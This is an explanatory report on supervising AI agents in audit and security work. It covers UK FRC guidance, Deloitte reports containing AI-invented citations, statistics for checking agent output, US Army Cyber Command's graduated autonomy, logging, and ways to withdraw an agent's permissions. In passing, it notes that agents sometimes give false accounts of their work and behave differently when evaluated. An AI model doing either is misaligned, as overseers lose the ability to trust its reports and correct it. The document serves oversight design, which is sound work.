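The FRC states that "the human auditor is always accountable", whatever tools the firm uses. Scottish Financial News' *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures* quotes Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, as saying, "You can't blame it on the box." Under existing UK standards, the firm and the engagement partner, who leads the audit, keep full responsibility for its quality.

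The FRC's guidance, like FINRA's supervision rule, leaves each firm to decide how much checking is enough. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that firms most often asked the FRC how much review is appropriate and what level of accuracy is acceptable. The FRC gives no number for either. A single number would probably be a mistake, because an error in a summary of minutes that the auditor also reads does less harm than an error in the score for a contract that nobody reads. But without any numerical examples, two firms could follow the guidance carefully and set very different standards.

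Daniel Clark, who chairs the technology faculty board of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), had a more specific complaint. He said in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that the material on automation bias was "buried in just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions automation bias in several other places, but never for more than a few words. It advises firms to teach "strategies for avoiding it" without naming any. This is a serious gap, given Parasuraman and Manzey's doubts about training.

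Clark also wanted advice on dealing with software vendors, because most AI tools in audit are features added to products that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, pointed out that smaller firms don't have the specialist teams the FRC has in mind. A small firm that buys its tools can't redesign them, and may not be able to test them thoroughly, so it has to depend more on human review.

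In June 2026, UK accountancy bodies issued a draft statement on the ethical use of AI (ACCA, *AI-related risks in audit*). In November, the FRC published advice on how firms can use AI and other technology while remaining independent of the companies they audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*).

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A failure at Deloitte in 2025 is unusually well documented because Australian government departments released much of the correspondence. Deloitte's staff used ordinary generative AI tools, not agents, and the work was an assurance review of a computer system, not an audit of accounts. But the reviewers had the same job as an auditor checking an agent's draft.

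In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to examine the system that automates penalties for people receiving welfare payments. DEWR agreed that Deloitte could use a tool based on ChatGPT to analyse the system's code. According to a Deloitte letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), the team also used AI just before finishing to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team regarded both tasks as part of publishing the report.

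The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, none of which exist. It also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and included an invented quotation from a judge, attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

A welfare academic noticed the false references and told a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, who contacted DEWR and Deloitte on 22 August. Five days later, when the report was more than seven weeks old, the journalist asked about the invented quotation.

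Deloitte's own review before delivery should have caught these errors. The firm had trained its staff to check all AI output against the source materials. According to its letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Looking for the two books in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes. Deloitte (2025) later apologised to DEWR and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

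DEWR also had a chance to notice the invented sources. Emails released by DEWR (2025) include a list of "formatting issues" that an official sent to Deloitte on 1 July. Three of the footnote links led to missing pages, and several others contained a stray space. The sources behind the three dead links turned out to be real. The official's checks could not have exposed the invented books and article, because their citations had no links. The timetable also left little time for a deeper check, since DEWR's feedback was due on Wednesday, Deloitte's corrections on Thursday and delivery on Friday.

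Deloitte first corrected the citations. In a letter on 22 August, it told DEWR that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list. The journalist's question about the judge soon showed that this was wrong. Six footnotes had cited different pages of the same nonexistent book, and Deloitte replaced them all with one real chapter, without page numbers. It replaced the nonexistent article on social security with a real one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. An author who had relied on a source would normally know which one it was, and a real publication added to a footnote later doesn't necessarily support the sentence it is cited for.

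The released papers also include a table in which someone, probably at DEWR, checked the sources one by one. The table shows that careful people make mistakes in this sort of work. The report cited an Ombudsman's investigation by the wrong number in several footnotes. The checker flagged the error in two of them but marked the same citation "accurate" in two others.

In September Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote to Deloitte asking it to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the letter, released with other papers (Rishniw, 2025), she complained that Deloitte had never told DEWR that AI caused the errors, although it had told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause. HCAMag's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* also reports that Deloitte's use of AI went beyond what DEWR had approved.

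Deloitte refunded A$97,587, or 22% of the contract's original value, and CFO Dive reports that DEWR confirmed the repayment. The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press and investigated whether Deloitte had broken the government's supplier code.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a full review of the report, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September. According to DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), DEWR replaced it again on 3 February 2026, seven months after the original, to make more corrections.

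Deloitte maintains that none of this changed its findings. That may be true, since much of the work was examining the system itself. But a reader who discovered that the judge's quotation was invented would have good reason to wonder whether anyone had checked the rest of the report.

### Later cases

A similar problem appeared in a healthcare report that Deloitte delivered to a Canadian province in May 2025. In *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, published that November, Paoli (2025) wrote that the report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. The provincial accountants' body told a complainant in May 2026 that it could not investigate. Canadian Accountant reports that this was because the province had hired Deloitte Inc. and not Deloitte LLP. Clients who expect a professional body to investigate a firm's work if something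 goes wrong should check which company is signing the contract.

In October 2026 Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on a A$166,000 study of merging three universities. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that a Reddit post, and then other critics, had pointed out references to sources that do not exist. The government told Deloitte to correct the study and reissue it. Guardian Australia then found arithmetic errors, including a stated total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million.

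Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Nobody has established whether AI also caused the wrong totals, and the government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the study's findings. The wrong totals are still useful to anyone planning a review, because checking every reference would have exposed the fake sources but could easily have missed a A$260 million mistake that a spreadsheet check would reveal immediately.

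### Three ways to check the work

A reviewer can trace an agent's claims to their sources, check only the exceptions the agent reports, or redo a sample of its work, and each method finds different mistakes.

Suppose an agent reads a company's 2,200 supplier contracts to find those that lack a required data-protection clause. It flags 200 contracts, passes the other 2,000 and drafts a report with 140 factual statements. A reviewer takes ten minutes to read a contract and five to check a statement. Reading every contract would take her 367 hours.

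| Method | Time | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every statement in the report | 12 hours | Invented sources and false descriptions | Contracts and facts that the report leaves out |
| Read the 200 flagged contracts | 33 hours | Contracts that the agent flagged wrongly | Contracts that it passed wrongly |
| Redo 60 of the 2,000 passed contracts, chosen at random | 10 hours | Common mistakes among the passed contracts | Rare mistakes |

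**Tracing** means confirming that a source exists, that it contains what the report attributes to it, and that it supports the conclusion. People often stop after the first step. Terry Carney's article existed under another title, but the journalist argued that it weighed against the recommendation Deloitte had used it to support. Deloitte disagreed. Settling that dispute required reading the article, not just looking up its title. Numbered passages, like those in the FRC's examples, make this check much quicker because the reviewer can go straight to the relevant paragraph.

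Checking even a small sample of a document's sources can reveal fabricated ones. Eight of the 141 footnotes in Deloitte's report cited Burton Crawford's nonexistent books or Adams's nonexistent article. A reviewer who checked the sources of 20 footnotes chosen at random would have had a 72% chance of finding at least one of those eight. At five minutes per footnote, the work would have taken less than two hours. If she found one, she should then have checked all the remaining footnotes.

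**Checking exceptions** means reading only the contracts the agent has flagged as wrong. This keeps the company from chasing suppliers whose contracts are fine. As with phishing emails, though, it misses the ones the agent wrongly passed, and the company may learn of a missing clause only after a supplier has lost the company's customer data.

**Redoing a sample** is the only one of the three that can estimate how often the agent passes a bad contract. The reviewer should work from the original contracts and record her answers before seeing the agent's. She also needs to choose the contracts at random, because if she picks those with the highest risk scores, as the tool in the FRC's revenue example does, she can't estimate how many mistakes there are among the rest.

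For this job, a sensible review would combine all three methods and take about 55 hours. A single narrative report has no large set of similar items to sample, and one false statement in it may matter more than fifty others. The reviewer should therefore trace every statement that someone might act on, recalculate the totals, and spend some time searching the original records for what the draft omits.

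### What a clean sample proves

If the reviewer redoes 60 of the 2,000 contracts the agent passed and finds no mistakes, this is weaker evidence than it looks that the agent is almost always right.

If a share p of the passed contracts is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no wrong ones is approximately:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, or 100 wrong contracts among the 2,000, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.95⁶⁰, which is 4.6%. So a reviewer would have to be fairly unlucky to miss all 100, but it could happen about once in 22 such samples. To find the highest error rate that the clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence, she sets the formula equal to 0.05:

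p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

That is about 97 contracts. The true number may well be far lower, and could be zero, because the sample only lets her reject rates much above 5%. A quick way to approximate this limit is to divide three by the sample size, here 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

If she finds one mistake, the limit rises to about 7.7%, or 153 contracts. To bring it down to 1%, she would need around 280 contracts without a mistake, which is about 47 hours of reading. (The simple formula gives 299, but she needs slightly fewer because 280 is a sizeable share of 2,000.)

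A small sample is especially poor at finding rare mistakes. If the agent has wrongly passed ten contracts, a sample of 60 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. This may be acceptable if each missing clause is a minor breach. If a single missing clause could lead to the company losing its licence, she needs another method, such as an ordinary text search for contracts that lack the standard wording.

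The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake she sees. If she catches only 80%, the error rate could be as high as about 6%, or 122 contracts, even when she finds no mistakes in the sample. If she looks at the agent's answers first and catches only 54% of its mistakes, as analysts in the phishing trial did with wrongly cleared attacks, the limit rises to 9%, or 180 contracts. Her real catch rate could be quite different because she is reviewing contracts rather than emails, but hiding the agent's answers adds almost nothing to her work.

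Mistakes may also cluster. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 contracts are poor scans and the agent misreads them all. A random sample of 60 has about a 30% chance of including none of them. A reviewer who knows about the scans should take a separate sample from them, and do the same for contracts in another language or from a company her employer has just bought.

The result applies only to the contracts from which the reviewer drew the sample. If the vendor changes the underlying model in June, a clean sample from March is weak evidence about the contracts the agent reads in July. The FRC lists an update that materially changes a tool's performance as one reason to recertify it, and the reviewer should draw a new sample at the same time.

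## Widening or withdrawing an agent's freedom to act

When an agent's work keeps passing review, the organisation using it will want to let it do more on its own. Graduated autonomy means widening an agent's freedom in steps, as evidence builds up that it is reliable. People supervise the agent and keep records, someone assesses those records, and named people decide whether to give the agent more freedom or less.

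The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend starting an agent with restricted access, for example in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and adding access and autonomy in phases. Evaluation should continue throughout so that the organisation can restrict the agent again after failures. The agencies don't specify how much evidence, such as the number of cases handled correctly, justifies each step.

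### US Army Cyber Command

US Army Cyber Command defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, and it is seeking autonomous agents for attack as well (Biddle, 2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*). In July 2025 it already had an AI governance board and a plan to reach semi-autonomous agents by 2033 (Roman, 2025, *Forging the Future*). In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people who build and train agents.

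The task force gives each agent a role that people already perform, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual machines for signs of attack). In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says the agent has a job qualification record, goes through training and starts its first mission with a human watching. If it makes a mistake, he says, people teach it the right way and it retrains.

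Using human roles is practical because people who have done a job know what good work looks like and can write the test. But a qualification designed for people doesn't cover the mistakes that only agents tend to make, so an agent needs extra tests for these. For example, a person who qualifies as a host analyst is unlikely to invent a web address and report it as evidence, as the university's agent did.

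By August, the command had 17 groups of agents, which it calls mission elements, searching the Defense Department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The command's leaders met daily to decide which risks a human should answer for and which an agent could, though at that point humans answered for all of them. In October, Eubank said that agents work in a sandbox before they enter the Army's network, and that the command reduces their guardrails step by step as they learn (*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026).

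Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports that every team of agents checked in with a human team daily and that the governance board decided which tasks an agent was allowed to do unsupervised. Eubank said that all work was still "human-in-the-loop".

A daily check-in puts a human in the loop only if the agents wait for it before acting. Otherwise the humans are on the loop at best. In August, Eubank described the humans as "in and on the loop". He also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, each daily check-in would cover about three months of one officer's work, of which the human team could check only a small part.

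The command has not published its agents' error rates, how many of their mistakes the supervisors catch, or the board's criteria. It also hasn't said whether the board has ever refused an agent more freedom or taken a task back. Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed", but that doesn't rule out errors such as dismissing a real intrusion as harmless. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an adversary would like to know which attacks the agents miss. Publishing how many checked cases the board requires would reveal much less.

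The Army has published figures for other AI tools, but they would not be enough to decide whether to widen or withdraw an agent's freedom to act. Panoptic Junction, which looks for threats on Army networks, detected malicious activity with an 87% success rate as a prototype. Roman gives no false alarm rate, without which nobody can tell what share of the tool's alarms are real. AFCEA reports that the Army is now asking how to let the tool act on the threats it finds. A detection rate can't show whether those actions would be right. The U.S. Army's *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* describes a compliance tool that took five minutes to do a review that would take an expert a week, with 89% accuracy. These results come from a pilot on a single food management system, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate wrongly passed items from wrongly failed ones.

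The board is also under pressure to move quickly. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that Eubank told reporters in April, "It's not just about augmenting the human," and added that otherwise the Army would fall further behind than it believed. Any board in this position should write down the evidence it requires before it sees the results, because at the deadline it will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

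### What to record

The evidence for a decision comes from individual cases, so the organisation needs a record of each one that an outsider could follow.

| What to record | What the board can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Whether the agent looked up what it claimed to know |
| Sources | Where each fact came from, and whether an attacker could have written it |
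| Approvals, with the reviewer's name, what she saw and how long she took | Whether anyone had a real chance to check |
| Refusals | What the agent would have done if left alone |
| Reasons for each decision | Whether a refusal was due to the agent's mistake or something else |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions | Whether the evidence is about the agent now in use |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritising cases in which a reviewer refused an action or the agent hit a guardrail. Suppose reviewers refused 30 of an agent's proposals to isolate laptops last quarter. If the agent had picked the wrong laptop in 25 of them, it isn't ready to work alone. If the laptops were infected but reviewers refused because the owners were busy with something like a board presentation, the agent may only need a rule about when to act. One line from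 the reviewer is enough to distinguish these cases, but it has to be written at the time because the reviewer probably won't remember the reason three months later.

When an agent dismisses an alert by itself, reviewers have no approval or refusal to examine. The record should therefore include the searches that found nothing, because the agents Tsegai and colleagues tested often took an empty result as a sign that all was well.

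On 4 June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agentic AI to the government's AI technical standard. The agency requires government bodies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them alone over several steps. It also advises them to keep the prompts that agents write and the inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. In the earlier example of the fraudulent supplier payment, those prompts would show that the planning agent had asked for "current" bank details rather than confirmed ones.

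The addendum also suggests documenting a model's step-by-step reasoning. This record can help an investigator decide where to look, but it doesn't prove what happened, because agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work. The five countries' agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs. They also warn that logs of long reasoning chains can be so large and repetitive that the useful parts are hard to find.

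In the EU, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. This duty starts on the same dates as the oversight rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission page). Providers have a matching duty under Article 19 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

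Most security and audit agents probably fall outside these rules, but their deployers could use the rules as a starting point. Six months is too short for audit work, where a mistake may surface a year later. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so if the vendor hosts the agent, the customer should make sure the contract gives it access to the tool calls. An automatic log may show that a reviewer clicked "approve" without showing why. IAPP lists other evidence of oversight: a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

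### What a 98% approval rate means

If reviewers approved 98% of an agent's last 1,000 proposals, the agent may have made 20 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught, or 100 mistakes, of which they caught 20. A board that saw only the approval rate would treat both cases alike, although the second involves five times as many mistakes.

To tell the two groups of reviewers apart, the organisation can add proposals it knows are wrong to the queue. If it adds 20, the first group should catch nearly all of them and the second only about four.

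Now suppose a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, or 70%. With so few cases, luck matters a good deal. One standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the share caught, n is the number planted and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 20, this gives (0.796 ± 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or roughly 48% to 85%. The reviewer might therefore miss anywhere from about one in seven of the agent's mistakes to about half of them.

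Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. In the earlier payment server example, human approval was worthwhile if the reviewer caught more than about 15% of wrong shutdowns, so even 48% would be more than enough. If the company's policy requires reviewers to catch 80%, the result doesn't settle whether she meets it. Catching 140 out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 63–76% and show that she falls short. A score of 17 out of 20 the following month would be weak evidence that she had improved, since chance could easily produce a difference of three.

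The result also helps estimate the agent's own error rate. If this reviewer rightly refused 20 of the 1,000 real proposals and catches 70% of mistakes, the agent probably made about 29 mistakes. Using the ends of the interval for the catch rate gives 23 to 42, but the true uncertainty is wider because the 20 refusals are also subject to chance. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

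The best source of realistic errors is therefore the agent's own past mistakes. The next best is a correct proposal with one detail changed, such as the name of the machine. The test should include wrong dismissals as well as wrong actions. The organisation should score each kind of error separately, because a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have caught every wrong machine name and missed every invented lookup. It should also count the correct proposals she refuses, because someone who refused everything would catch all 20 errors. Bono's phishing trial planted only one missed attack per analyst, which was enough to compare groups but not to measure an individual analyst's catch rate.

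### Planting errors in live security work

Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then notifies the screener that the image was a test. In a SOC, it is harder to keep the test separate from the real work.

At half an hour of staff time per case, 20 planted errors take ten hours and 200 take a hundred. Planted cases can also cause harm if nobody contains them. If a reviewer approves a fake proposal to shut down a server, the software must block the command before it reaches the server. If she correctly spots a planted attack, she may wake the head of infrastructure or disconnect a working database, and her colleagues may be slower to respond to a real attack while they investigate the fake one. Somebody on every shift therefore needs to know which cases are fake and be able to end the test immediately.

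Fake cases can also contaminate the records. If an analyst turns her correction of a fake case into a lesson for Microsoft's phishing agent, she could accidentally train it on an invented attack. The organisation has to remove fake cases from its statistics, its agent's lessons and any threat information it shares with others.

Frequent tests also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. A reviewer who handles 40 cases a shift, one of them with a planted error, will see 20 planted errors in a month of 20 shifts. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, she will see 16 real errors in the same month. The planted errors more than double the total she sees, which may make her more alert than usual. Spreading them over several months reduces this effect but delays the result.

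Staff should know that tests happen, though not when, and should treat every case as real until told otherwise. If they suspect managers will use the results to decide whom to dismiss, they may start refusing anything doubtful. A low score can have causes outside the reviewer's control. If every reviewer misses the same six errors, the prompt probably doesn't show what they need to see.

A SOC that can't run such tests safely can replay old cases on a separate system. The reviewers will know they are being tested, though, so their catch rate will probably be higher than on a normal shift.

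### When to reopen the decision

A decision to let an agent work alone rests on evidence about one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. Army Cyber Command sensibly retrains agents after mistakes, but each retraining produces a somewhat different agent. As with the supplier contracts, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. If people check 50 cases a week, that takes six weeks, so they will never gather enough evidence about any one version of an agent that is retrained every week.

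The organisation could keep the agent unchanged while people assess it. After a small update, the organisation could replay a fixed set of old cases and also check a fresh sample, since the update may have fixed only the old cases. An agent that is given a new model should go back to supervised work.

A change to one of an agent's tools can change its results even if the model stays the same. For example, if an update makes the tool that opens email attachments fail silently on one type of file, the agent will get an empty result for those attachments and may start clearing malicious emails that it used to catch. The five countries' agencies recommend testing agents under changes of model, tools and access, and varying when tests happen and whether other agents are present. Because agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, a good record in a sandbox is weaker evidence than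 one in supervised live work, and random checks should continue after the supervision ends.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The original permissions may have been reasonable, but the company did not review them as reliance on the agent grew.

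The Digital Transformation Agency advises Australian government bodies to monitor changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations as well as its behaviour. The network also changes, and Eubank, quoted in Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents*, expects the Army's to be different in 90 days. An organisation could set each permission to expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless someone reviews new evidence and renews it.

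### The way back

A decision to widen an agent's freedom to act can wait for a meeting, but an organisation often has to withdraw that freedom sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and a way to return to an earlier version that worked.

A company could decide, for example, that an agent loses the right to isolate laptops without human approval if a random check of 50 isolations finds three or more mistakes. If reviewers recognise every mistake, an agent with a 10% error rate would fail this check 89% of the time. An agent with a 2% error rate would fail about 8% of the time, which is acceptable if failing only leads to a few weeks of closer supervision. For server shutdowns, a single serious mistake might be enough to withdraw the right.

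The US Army has included several such controls in its supplier requirements for Project Griffin, a pilot to build agents that defend its networks. According to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), administrators must be able to adjust the confidence level the system must reach before it responds. They must also have a master switch that stops pending higher-tier actions within seconds, an "undo" function that reverses the agents' commands, and a complete audit trail. The Army has not yet shown that these controls work in practice.

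An undo function can reconnect an isolated laptop, but it can't recover data that an attacker stole after an agent wrongly dismissed an alert. When an organisation withdraws an agent's freedom to act, someone should therefore review the alerts the agent closed, at least those since it last passed a check.

The organisation also needs people to take over the work when it withdraws an agent. By Eubank's figures, one agent does the work of about 60 analytics support officers, and no command keeps that many in reserve. The organisation may have to return to an older version of the agent or leave some work undone, and it should decide in advance which work that would be. A SOC can test how well it would cope by switching the agent off for one quiet shift and counting the alerts still waiting at the end.
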